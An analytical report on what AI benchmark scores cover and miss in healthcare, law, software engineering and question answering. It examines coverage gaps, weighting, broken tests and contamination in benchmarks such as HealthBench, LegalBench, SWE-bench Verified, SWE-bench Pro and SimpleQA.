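| Kind of query | Number | Share of all queries | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing an ongoing condition | 1,037 | 5.5% | Forum posts (558) |
| Patient identified as 65 or older | 861 | 4.6% | Wearable data (659) |
| Text copied from a medical record | 110 | 0.6% | Forum posts (93) |
| Self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 109 | 0.6% | Forum posts (93) |

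Chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States, about seven times their share of the queries. Preventive care accounts for 23% of visits and 2.7% of queries. New symptoms are the only category that matches, at about 24% of both.

The 4.6% figure for older adults is weaker than it looks. The researchers turned each sleep case into three prompts and each fitness case into five, so the 659 wearable prompts about older people come from only 189 cases. Without the wearable data, the share of queries about older adults falls to 1.3%. But most of the remaining queries don't mention an age, and many could have come from older adults. The 4.6% is best read as the share of queries in which the system could tell that the patient was old and had to take that into account, for example when several medicines might interact.

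The format of benchmark items on self-harm and suicidal thoughts is an even bigger problem than their number. Only 14 of the 109 mentions are in HealthBench or the wearable data, and at most five are in conversations with more than one turn. A chatbot talking to someone in crisis has to respond to what the person says next, and these benchmarks barely test that.

The benchmarks also have gaps in country and language coverage. Malaria appears in 39 queries and tuberculosis in 25, although together they kill more than 1.8 million people a year. Of the six benchmarks, only HealthBench has any queries in languages other than English.

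### What the chronic-disease gap does to a score

A system could fail every query about managing a condition and still score 94.5% on the whole collection. To see what a more ordinary weakness would do, suppose a system succeeds on 70% of chronic-disease queries, 80% of preventive ones, 90% of new symptoms and 95% of everything else. These success rates are invented, but the shares are real. On the benchmark mix, the system scores

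0.055 × 70% + 0.027 × 80% + 0.242 × 90% + 0.676 × 95% = 92.0%

and on the mix of doctors' visits it scores

0.39 × 70% + 0.23 × 80% + 0.24 × 90% + 0.14 × 95% = 80.6%

The "everything else" category covers different things in the benchmarks and in visits. In the benchmarks, it is mostly general health education and wellness advice, and few people book an appointment just to learn what a disease is. The mismatch has little effect on the result because the category makes up only 14% of visits. Even a perfect success rate there would raise the second score only to 81.3%.

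A more serious problem is that the 5.5% depends on how the researchers defined intent. If someone with diabetes asks about a drug's side effects or a blood test, the query could be counted under medication or test results instead of chronic disease. If every query in those two categories came from a person with a chronic disease, the chronic share would rise to 19%. That is still about half of 39%, so the gap is real, but it may be much smaller than sevenfold.

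### Whether doctors' visits are the right target

One objection to comparing benchmarks with doctor visits is that people ask chatbots different things. They may use a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor, or to look up a word the doctor used. Rajkomar and colleagues accept that the two settings aren't equivalent. They also cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations on Microsoft Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved assessing a personal symptom or managing a condition. Many of the others could be general questions, so the benchmarks' large share of health education (29.3%) may be closer to real chatbot use than the visit mix is. Chat logs are the better source for the target mix when choosing a chatbot for the public, while visit data make more sense for a system that a clinic will use with its own patients.

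The objection doesn't justify including so few queries about suicide. Even if they were just as rare in real use, a wrong answer could lead to someone's death, and a developer would need enough of these queries in the benchmarks to measure how the system responds.

Another objection is that nobody has shown that models do worse on the neglected categories. Rajkomar and colleagues agree, and claim only that a gap in a benchmark leaves people without evidence either way. A system might be excellent at explaining discharge summaries, but an overall score that includes almost none of them isn't evidence that it is.

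However, they overstate the problem when they say that current benchmarks provide no evidence for these categories. The 1,037 queries about managing a condition are enough to measure a 70% success rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The 297 in HealthBench alone would give a standard error of 2.7 points. Publishers could therefore solve much of the problem for chronic disease by reporting a separate score for those queries. There are too few conversations about suicide to score, so someone would have to write more.

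### What goes into a medical index

An index combines several benchmarks into one score, so its coverage depends on which benchmarks it includes and how much each one counts. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) screened 388 candidate medical benchmarks for relevance, quality, availability and other criteria, and shortlisted eight. The team then ran the same eight models on each benchmark. It dropped three benchmarks because the top three models all scored at least 85, and dropped HealthBench because the models' scores were too close together. The team added a private benchmark of its own to the four public ones that remained.

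| Benchmark | Tasks | Whose work | What the system does | Effect of one task on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | Clinicians | Answers a clinician's question | 0.04 points |
| InclusionMed-DxFiles | 312 | Clinicians | Diagnoses a published hospital case | 0.06 points |
| PhysicianBench | 100 | Clinicians | Works in a patient's record | 0.20 points |
| CHI-Bench | 75 | Administrators | Handles insurance approvals and care management | 0.27 points |
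| ALE-CLI, health tasks | 22 | Medical researchers | Writes code and analyses data | 0.91 points |

The team arranges benchmarks in a grid with three roles (patients and the public, healthcare professionals, administrators) and three capabilities (knowledge, reasoning, and agency, which means carrying out actions or producing finished work). The five benchmarks fill three of the nine cells, and none of them covers the patient and public role or the knowledge capability.

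Some of these gaps come from the screening rather than from a shortage of tests. A benchmark on which every model scores nearly the same is useless for ranking, so dropping it makes sense. But a hospital deciding whether a system is safe to offer to patients may care more about how high the scores are than how the models rank. Rajkomar and colleagues tagged about three quarters of HealthBench's queries as coming from consumers, and the index has no replacement for HealthBench.

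The team could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those (94%) were tied to the United States. Because the other 696 had no identifiable country, the American share of all the tasks could be anywhere from 31% to 98%. The team also tagged each task by stage of care. Only seven were about follow-up and monitoring, which suggests that tests for professionals cover long-term care as thinly as tests for consumers do.

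Each benchmark counts for 20% of the index, whatever its size. As the table shows, one research-computing task therefore moves a model's score about 24 times as much as one clinician's question. Equal weights are easy to understand, but they don't reflect how much of healthcare each benchmark represents.

The breakdowns are more useful than the total. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led the index with 49.1 points. It scored 55.0 on the tests for healthcare professionals and 25.3 on CHI-Bench, the test for administrators. CHI-Bench has a strict pass-or-fail rule, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. GLM-5.3 ranked 14th on the tests for professionals and 4th on the one for administrators. On HealthBench Professional, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 49.5 in internal medicine and 30.0 in psychiatry, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.0 in internal medicine and 70.2 in psychiatry. Psychiatry has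 at most 64 tasks across all five benchmarks, so the psychiatry scores are rough estimates, but a psychiatric clinic should still look at them before the overall ranking.

*InclusionMed* also gives a newer result for PhysicianBench, with Claude Fable 5.1 solving 62% of the tasks. The ten highest-ranked models passed about 86% of the individual checkpoints, but the median model solved only half the tasks, because missing one step fails the whole task. Readers shown only the 86% under a healthcare label would trust these systems with a patient's record much more than readers shown only the 50%.

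Artificial Analysis has a Healthcare & Medical Index that also combines selected benchmarks into one score. A buyer can't tell from its name whether it covers the same work as InclusionMed's. Before comparing a model's position on the two, a buyer should compare their components and weights and check which of the nine cells each one fills.

### What LegalBench tests

For a legal score, the equivalent questions are what kind of legal work the system did, what documents it worked from and which country's law applied. LegalBench groups its 162 tasks into six types of legal reasoning, including spotting which legal issue a set of facts raises, applying a rule to facts and interpreting a text. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes LegalBench as grounded in common law, the tradition of England and the United States, in which courts rely heavily on earlier decisions.

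Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 15 of the 162 tasks. To balance the selection, they randomly drew a quarter of the tasks in each type of reasoning, up to five per type. The number of records (individual test questions) varied widely between tasks.

| What the system reads | Tasks | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about citizenship law | 1 | 9,306 | 44.0% |
| A post from someone who may have a legal problem | 3 | 5,100 | 24.1% |
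| A clause from a privacy policy | 2 | 3,066 | 14.5% |
| A contract clause that may grant a licence | 1 | 1,396 | 6.6% |
| A sentence that may define a term | 1 | 1,337 | 6.3% |
| Facts that may put a case in US federal court | 2 | 600 | 2.8% |
| A contract that may fall under the US commercial code | 1 | 94 | 0.4% |
| Other material, including merger agreements | 4 | 268 | 1.3% |

The selection of 15 tasks is balanced across types of reasoning, but the records are unevenly divided among the tasks. One task, on citizenship, supplies 9,306 of the 21,167 records. By the effective-number formula, the records are about as concentrated as if they were split equally among four tasks.

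This can have a large effect on an average. Suppose a system gets 95% of the citizenship questions right and 60% of the records in each of the other 14 tasks. Its score is 75% if someone pools all the records, but 62% if they average the 15 task scores. Both numbers could appear under the label "legal reasoning", and the pooled score is higher mostly because the task's makers happened to produce so many citizenship questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues give each dataset equal weight in their headline results, which keeps LegalBench from outweighing the medical and financial questions. That doesn't determine how the tasks within LegalBench are weighted, which a reader has to check separately.

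The answer format is narrow too. At least 95% of the records ask for a yes or a no, so random guessing would get about half of them right. In one task, the system identifies whether a post discusses a housing problem. That would help direct people to the right legal aid office, but the task doesn't include telling a tenant what to do about an eviction notice.

Other legal benchmarks are similar to LegalBench in this respect. In *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence*, Hou, Ye and colleagues (2025) sorted the tasks in ten legal benchmarks into seven capabilities. All ten emphasised classification, which means assigning a text to a category. Arithmetic, such as adding up the money involved in a crime, was underrepresented. Hou and colleagues define classification broadly enough to include predicting a court's judgment, and they don't say what share of the items are classification.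 One likely reason for the emphasis is that benchmark makers often reformat older datasets, many of which date from a time when language software could do no more than sort text.

### Whose law it is

A medical benchmark from another country is often still partly useful, but in law the correct answer can depend on the country. One question in *TW-LegalBench* concerns a widowed parent with two sons. The parent gave one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other the same amount to open a shop, then died and left 3 million. The question is how much the first son inherits.

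The correct answer is 2.25 million. Under Article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code, the money for the shop counts as an advance on the inheritance, while the money for studying doesn't, according to the answer key. Adding the 1.5 million advance to the 3 million makes the estate 4.5 million. Each son is entitled to half, with the shopkeeper's advance deducted from his share. Of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested, 11 answered half of the 3 million, as most people would, and the other two answered 0.75 million. Skill with American contract clauses wouldn't help a model that doesn't know Article 1173.

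The benchmark has three parts: 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official exams, 117 essay questions from the exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors, and 14,325 criminal judgments, of which 535 serve as test cases. In the last part, the model reads the facts of a case and has to name the relevant statutes and predict the sentence. The results depend heavily on the part:

- On the multiple-choice questions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 81.0% right. It did better in constitutional law (89.4%) than in administrative law (78.1%), which has many obscure and frequently amended statutes.
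- On the essays, five models passed the threshold for lawyers, but none passed the much higher one for judges and prosecutors.
- On the judgments, no model cited the correct statute even 10% of the time.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. The differences between the parts are more likely to last than the scores. For example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B scored within three points of each other on multiple choice, but Qwen fully met more than twice as many of the essay criteria.

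*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 15 models. Its benchmark has 1,042 questions in ten areas of law, written mostly by law students and a project team and reviewed by specialists. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. That score measures how well an answer matches an expert's, not the share of answers that were right. In a separate check, only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong ones or didn't exist.

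The models ranked in almost the same order on the multiple-choice questions as on the written answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A Colombian law firm could therefore use the multiple-choice test to choose between two models, but a score of 90.5% would not mean it could skip checking the chosen model's work.

Neither study gave its models an equivalent test on American law, so we can't tell how much less accurate they are on other countries' laws. The Colombian questions might simply be harder. Some evidence suggests that language alone isn't the main obstacle. When Chen and colleagues translated the 2024 Taiwanese exam questions into English, GPT-4o's average accuracy stayed about the same. Its accuracy rose on laws that Taiwan had modelled on American ones and fell in areas with specific local thresholds, such as tax.

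Most countries have no benchmark of this kind. Manrique and colleagues describe an earlier review that found 41 legal benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. Only six covered Latin America, all about Brazil. A legal score reported without a country most likely reflects the law of a few large countries. For lawyers elsewhere, it is evidence about a system's reading and reasoning but not about its knowledge of local law.

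### Research, drafting and advice

Both the Taiwanese and the Colombian tests make the model answer from memory. That is a fair way to find out what it knows, but a lawyer who cites a statute is expected to look it up. The very low citation scores therefore apply to a model without a legal database. A product that includes one could do much better, though not necessarily well. Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier study by Magesh and colleagues of commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering. These tools, including products from Lexis and Westlaw, still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time. Readers of a legal research score therefore need to know whether the system could search, and what it could search in.

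Some benchmarks involve writing. Hou and colleagues list CLERC, in which a model finds relevant US federal cases and writes legal analysis, and LexSumm, in which it summarizes legal documents from several jurisdictions. The Taiwanese essays and the longer Colombian questions require an argument that applies a rule to a set of facts. But the Colombian benchmark has only 55 of these longer questions, and two are on family law, which is too few to support a separate family law score.

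A study by Salinas and colleagues, which Manrique and colleagues also describe, comes closest to testing advice. Sixteen American law professors rated short answers to legal questions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and preferred the models' answers. This is good evidence that models can write short answers that experts respect, but clients rarely present their problems as well-formed questions.

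All of these tests start after someone else has done the first part of the job. A lawyer has to get the facts from a client who leaves out the embarrassing ones, work out which documents are missing, and decide whether a claim is worth the cost of bringing it. Afterwards, the lawyer may spend months negotiating a draft with the other side, under deadlines. Tests in which an AI system acts over many steps would be the natural way to measure this work, but legal work made up only 0.3% of the examples in Wang and colleagues' sample of agent benchmarks. A law firm that wants to hand such work to an AI system will have to build a test from its own closed files.

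## Checking a software-engineering score

Many software-engineering scores are based on past changes to open-source programs. Users file issues in a program's repository to report bugs or request features. A programmer who wants to resolve an issue submits a proposed change, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the program. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into a benchmark. An AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change, and has to write its own change, or patch. The patch earns the point if it passes the tests that came with the human programmer's change and older tests that check whether the rest of the program still works.

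This is much closer to a programmer's job than a multiple-choice exam is to a doctor's, but a score of 80% does not mean that the system can do 80% of the job.

### What to look up

The first things to check are the programming languages and repositories, because scores vary so much between them. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, a later benchmark of the same type, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some repositories, while some models solved more than half in others (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025).

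The next check is what kind of work the tasks involve. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists eight kinds of programming work, drawn from discussions on GitHub and the question site Stack Overflow. Fixing bugs is one. The others are building new features, extending old ones, reorganising code without changing what it does (refactoring), making it faster, explaining it, writing tests for it, and setting up the systems it runs on.

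The size of the tasks also matters, whether a report gives it in lines of code, files or working hours. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, and an average attempt at one uses 27.2 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. When it came out in June, the leading coding agents solved fewer than 30% of its tasks, although the best scores on the short tasks of SWE-bench Verified had already passed 80%.

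A reader should also find out how clearly the tasks are described and what the tests check. Both can change what a score means even when the code and the bugs stay the same.

The last thing to check is the scaffold, which can change a model's score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the model DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Spending limits have a similar effect. In Deng and colleagues' main results, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks, but it solved only 17.6% in a run with a $2 cost limit.

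Developers don't always run every task, either. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and Epoch uses 484. This is a minor problem by comparison. Leaving out 16 tasks, as Epoch does, could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably shifts it much less.

### What SWE-bench Verified contains

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, in August 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as a more reliable test of whether models can "solve real-world software issues". For the next year and a half, the "coding" score in model announcements usually came from SWE-bench Verified.

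All 500 issues come from Python programs, and there are only 12 repositories. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 231 of the issues. The other repositories supply 75, 44, 34, 32, 22, 22, 19, 10, 8, 2 and 1. The effective number of repositories, by the same formula as for categories, is

500² / (231² + 75² + … + 1²) = 250,000 / 64,600 = 3.9

The benchmark is therefore about as concentrated as one with its issues split equally among four repositories. A system could score 80% while failing every issue from the seven smallest repositories, which together have only 84.

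Most of the tasks are bug fixes. Brand and Denain cite an analysis by Amazon that classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify the same 500 tasks and found 86.4% bug fixes, 13.6% feature requests and no refactoring. The two analyses disagree about the remainder, but the share of bug fixes is reliable because it is nearly the same in both.

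The fixes are also small. Engineers who reviewed the tasks estimated how long each would take someone who already knew the code. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports 194 tasks at under 15 minutes, 261 at 15 minutes to an hour, 42 at one to four hours, and three at more than four hours, so 91% of the benchmark falls under an hour. These estimates may be optimistic. Brand and Denain mention a small trial in which engineers fixed four of the "under 15 minutes" issues and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Patch size doesn't depend on the estimates. The median human fix adds four lines and removes two, and 429 of the 500 fixes change a single file.

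The evidence supports the label "small, clearly described bug fixes in popular open-source Python projects, nearly half of them in Django". If that is too long for a table, "small Python bug fixes" is still far better than "software engineering".

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, use the term "meaning gap" for the difference between such a score and the claims people base on it. They took models that other researchers had trained to do well on SWE-bench and tested them on different Django tasks, such as writing a missing function from its description. The extra training brought little or no improvement on these tasks, even though Django is the repository SWE-bench Verified covers best. The models were small, open and specially trained, so the result may not hold for large companies' general-purpose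 models. But it does show that a higher score on bug fixes can come without any gain on related coding tasks.

### How the filters narrowed it

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests. Each later step removed some kinds of work more than others, which unintentionally produced a benchmark of small bug fixes.

| Step | Tasks left | What is missing or becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|
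| Collect pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories | About 90,000 | Other languages, companies' private code, neglected projects |
| Keep merged changes that resolve an issue, alter the test files and make at least one failing test pass | 2,294 | Design discussions, documentation, changes to speed or structure that no test detects |
| Draw a random sample for engineers to review | 1,699 | Nothing in particular |
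| Keep tasks with a clear description and fair tests | 500 | Vague requests, features that could be built in many ways |

Brand and Denain attribute the dominance of small issues to both the second and the last step. A bug usually has one right outcome, which a short test can check. A large feature might have a dozen reasonable designs, and most tests written for one design will often fail the others, so careful reviewers remove the task. The human solution involves 1.7 files on average in SWE-bench and 1.3 in SWE-bench Verified.

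Each filter is justified. A program can't grade a patch without tests, and it's unfair to fail a system for guessing wrong about an ambiguous request. But the review that removed broken items also worsened coverage, and OpenAI advertised only the improvement in its announcement.

Clear task descriptions also affect scores. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a collection of more than 229,000 prompts from developers who agreed to have their sessions with coding agents recorded. Kim and colleagues compared 718 opening requests from an earlier version with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and added little or nothing else, as in "this crashes on empty input, fix it". Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were that bare. Most of the benchmark tasks also included details such as how to reproduce the bug or what the program should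 do instead.

Kim and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks to match the length and style of real requests, keeping the code and tests the same. The success rates of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. For bug fixes, including a statement of what the program should do raised the success rate by about 8 points, while including steps for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference. Some of the drop may be unfair, because a short request can omit behaviour that the tests still require. A real developer would also notice a wrong guess and send a second message.

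The same data suggest a larger gap. Of the 5,851 recorded sessions that Kim and colleagues started with, only 1,589 (27%) opened with a request to write new code or to debug. They set aside the other sessions because SWE-bench has no tasks like them. The developers in SWE-chat work on public repositories and volunteered to be recorded, so they aren't typical of the profession. But a benchmark of bugs and features would miss much of what even these developers ask for.

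### What the tests don't check

A patch that passes every test may still be unacceptable to any maintainer. In a study published in March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 repositories to review 296 patches, including 265 that had passed the tests, by five AI models. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, why. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it.

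Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points lower than the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

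Some rejections were for code quality, for instance because the patch was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These rejections show a coverage gap in the scoring rule rather than in the items. The issues are real, but resolving them in practice includes writing code that other people can maintain, which the tests don't measure. Adding another 500 issues with the same kind of tests would not close the gap. A publisher could either have people review the patches or narrow the claim from "resolves issues" to "passes the project's tests".

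Other patches were rejected because they didn't fix the bug. The tests were supposed to catch those. Since a wrong attempt can earn the point, the items are broken by the definitions used here. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for half of SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. About 20% of the patches failed. In one Django task, the program has to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches that skipped the conversion had passed. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

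METR's result covers only three repositories, which contain 95 of the 500 issues and don't include Django. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after a maintainer objects, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may write tidier code. The study is more useful as evidence that a patch can pass tests without being mergeable than as a measure of how much to lower today's scores.

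### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

One problem was broken tasks. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve reliably, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that models tended to fail. But those 82 tasks alone are 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated.

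The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Given a fragment of one issue about logging in to Django, GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix.

Neither reason has to do with coverage. The benchmark had been limited to small Python bug fixes since the day OpenAI released it.

### What SWE-bench Pro changed

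OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had built it with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, including private code they bought from startups. Most published scores use the 731 public tasks.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public part |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Languages | Python | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go |
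| Repositories | 12 | 11 |
| Largest repository's share | 46% | At most 14% |
| Effective number of repositories | 3.9 | At least 7.3 |
| Bug fixes | 86.4% | 56.5% |
| Feature requests | 13.6% | 43.2% |
| Average files changed | 1.3 | 4.1 |

The shares of bug fixes and features come from Kim and colleagues, who classified both benchmarks the same way. The figures for the largest repository and the effective number follow from a limit of 100 tasks per repository. Deng and colleagues also excluded trivial edits, and the average solution changes 107 lines.

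SWE-bench Pro is therefore broader than SWE-bench Verified in almost every respect, although it has one fewer repository. A model can score very differently on the two. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 scored 80% on Verified and 55.6% on Pro.

Pro is no closer to ordinary work, though, in how much design it leaves to the model. Larger tasks allow more solutions, and tests written for one solution reject the rest. To prevent this, people added a list of requirements to each task, and often the names of the functions that the tests call. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for a library catalogue. Its requirements specify which file to change, what to call the new function, which fields to fill in, and what to do if a search returns two books. An engineer who received those instructions would have little left to design. When Deng and colleagues removed the additions, GPT-5's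 score dropped from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, so the score without the additions doesn't measure how well the model designs software either.

The public part also leaves out private code, which most professional programmers work on. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of the 276 tasks from startups' private code, compared with at least 25.9% of the public tasks.

### Why OpenAI withdrew its advice

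The best score on Pro's public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the public part, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and retracted its recommendation. The audit estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%).

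In some tasks, the tests require details that the description omits, or the description points towards the wrong behaviour. Others have what OpenAI calls "low-coverage tests", which let an incomplete solution pass. Low coverage in this sense is also a fault in individual tasks, not a gap in the kinds of programming the benchmark includes.

The audit also makes the 80.3% score hard to interpret. Even using the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, whether because the tests were too lenient, it guessed what they checked for, or it remembered the answer.

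OpenAI's two audits are thus not evidence against Pro's broader mix of languages and kinds of change, which is still the better one for someone choosing a coding system. A publisher who removed the broken tasks could keep much of that advantage, but would need to recompute the mix afterwards, since large features are probably harder to test fairly than small bugs and may be removed first.

### What "coding" refers to now

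When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model "the best model for software engineering to date" under the heading "Coding". The AI company Vellum went through the table behind the claim. The table includes Astra's scores of about 58% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where an agent works by typing commands, 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 and 64.5% on FrontierCode 1.1 Extended.

The claim that Astra is the best is weaker on DeepSWE than it sounds. Astra leads OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 1.4 points, which is fewer than two of the benchmark's 113 tasks. Meta had reported 75.4% for its model, Muse Spark 1.3, earlier the same week.

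The change of tests also means that readers can't use "coding" scores to track progress unless they check which test each score came from. Someone who saw only the labels could compare GPT-5.2's 80% on SWE-bench Verified in December 2025 with Astra's 58% on Terminal-Bench nine months later and conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at programming.

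## Checking a question-answering or retrieval score

Many AI products answer questions in two steps. One component finds relevant documents, then a language model reads them and writes an answer. The component-task label "retrieval" usually refers to the first step. A score labelled "question answering" may come from the second step alone, from both steps together, or from a model that had no documents.

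### Four tests called "question answering"

In *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argue that question answering is a format rather than a task. A question can be about anything. "What is 2 + 3?" and "Who killed JFK?" have little in common beyond being questions, so answering one correctly is poor evidence that a system can answer the other.

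*QA Dataset Explosion* (2021) suggests replacing each question with a number to check whether a dataset tests the understanding of questions at all. If every item reads "What is the sentiment of this sentence?", the number 1 would work just as well, and the dataset is really a classification test. Almost any language task can be phrased as a question. The paper gives the example of translation, which becomes "What is the translation of X into German?"

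Gardner and colleagues think researchers should keep using the question-answering format because it suits cases where people actually ask questions and is a flexible way to probe whether a system has understood a text. But they think the term "question answering" needs a qualifier to specify which kind.

The most useful qualifier for a score is what information the system had available when it answered. One question in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno. The same question can appear in four different tests.

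| What the system gets | What it has to do | Ability measured |
|---|---|---|
| The question and a page about the award's winners | Find 2010 and copy the name | Reading |
| Only the question | Remember the name from training | Recall |
| The question and a search engine | Choose search terms, pick a page and read it, or remember the name and confirm it | A mixture of searching, reading and recall |
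| The question and four names | Pick one | Recognition, elimination and luck |

Scores labelled "question answering" can differ greatly depending on whether the model could use tools. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a revised set of SimpleQA questions. The best model scored 55.6 out of 100 without tools, while performance was nearly perfect with tools such as search.

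Scores from tests that allow search are the hardest to interpret, because the system may be able to answer without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested several models without search tools on questions from BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark. One model still answered 44.5% correctly in at least one of four attempts. *REDSearcher* (2026) therefore recommends looking at the gap between a system's scores with and without tools. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) found that web search helped some models much more than others, so readers can't estimate one model's gap from other models' results.

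Models can rely less on memory when questions are about recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the 90 days before it was built, and every model tested scored below 2% on them without search. *LiveSearch* (2026) asks for financial facts that change, such as a company's latest closing share price. Six recent systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored between 70.9% and 76.7% on it.

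Multiple-choice tests, such as the medical exams used for many healthcare scores, reward lucky guesses. With four options, a system that knows 47% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest will score about 60%. Careless question writers can also give the answer away. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) includes an automatic check that no option stands out by its capitalisation or punctuation.

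A score on short questions is also weak evidence of how accurate a model's reports and biographies will be. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models for the same facts alone and as part of a longer request, and the answers differed systematically. For example, a model can give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong when writing about his life.

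### How OpenAI chose the SimpleQA questions

SimpleQA measures recall with 4,326 questions produced by OpenAI's trainers, people who write and check data. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would never change. The trainer could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A second trainer then answered the question independently, and OpenAI dropped it if the two trainers disagreed. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty.

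The rules require a single permanent answer, so many of the answers are dates (32.8%) or people's names (24.1%). They also exclude requests for advice and questions on which experts disagree. Some trainers seem to have reused a formula, since Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions to make SimpleQA Verified, and they measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as they made the cuts.

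| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Remove questions that share a source or closely resemble each other | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose web sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Repair or remove questions with conflicting sources, and accept nearly correct numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
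| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Fixing faulty questions raised the model's score by 4.4 points. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 easy questions to leave developers more room for improvement, which lowered the same model's score by 2.8 points.

Question selection can also affect how models compare. At several stages, Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original, while o4-mini, which was not used in the selection, scored 2.9 points higher. Other things changed between the two versions, but one would expect a model to score lower when questions are chosen partly because it got them wrong.

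### Why a SimpleQA score is not an error rate

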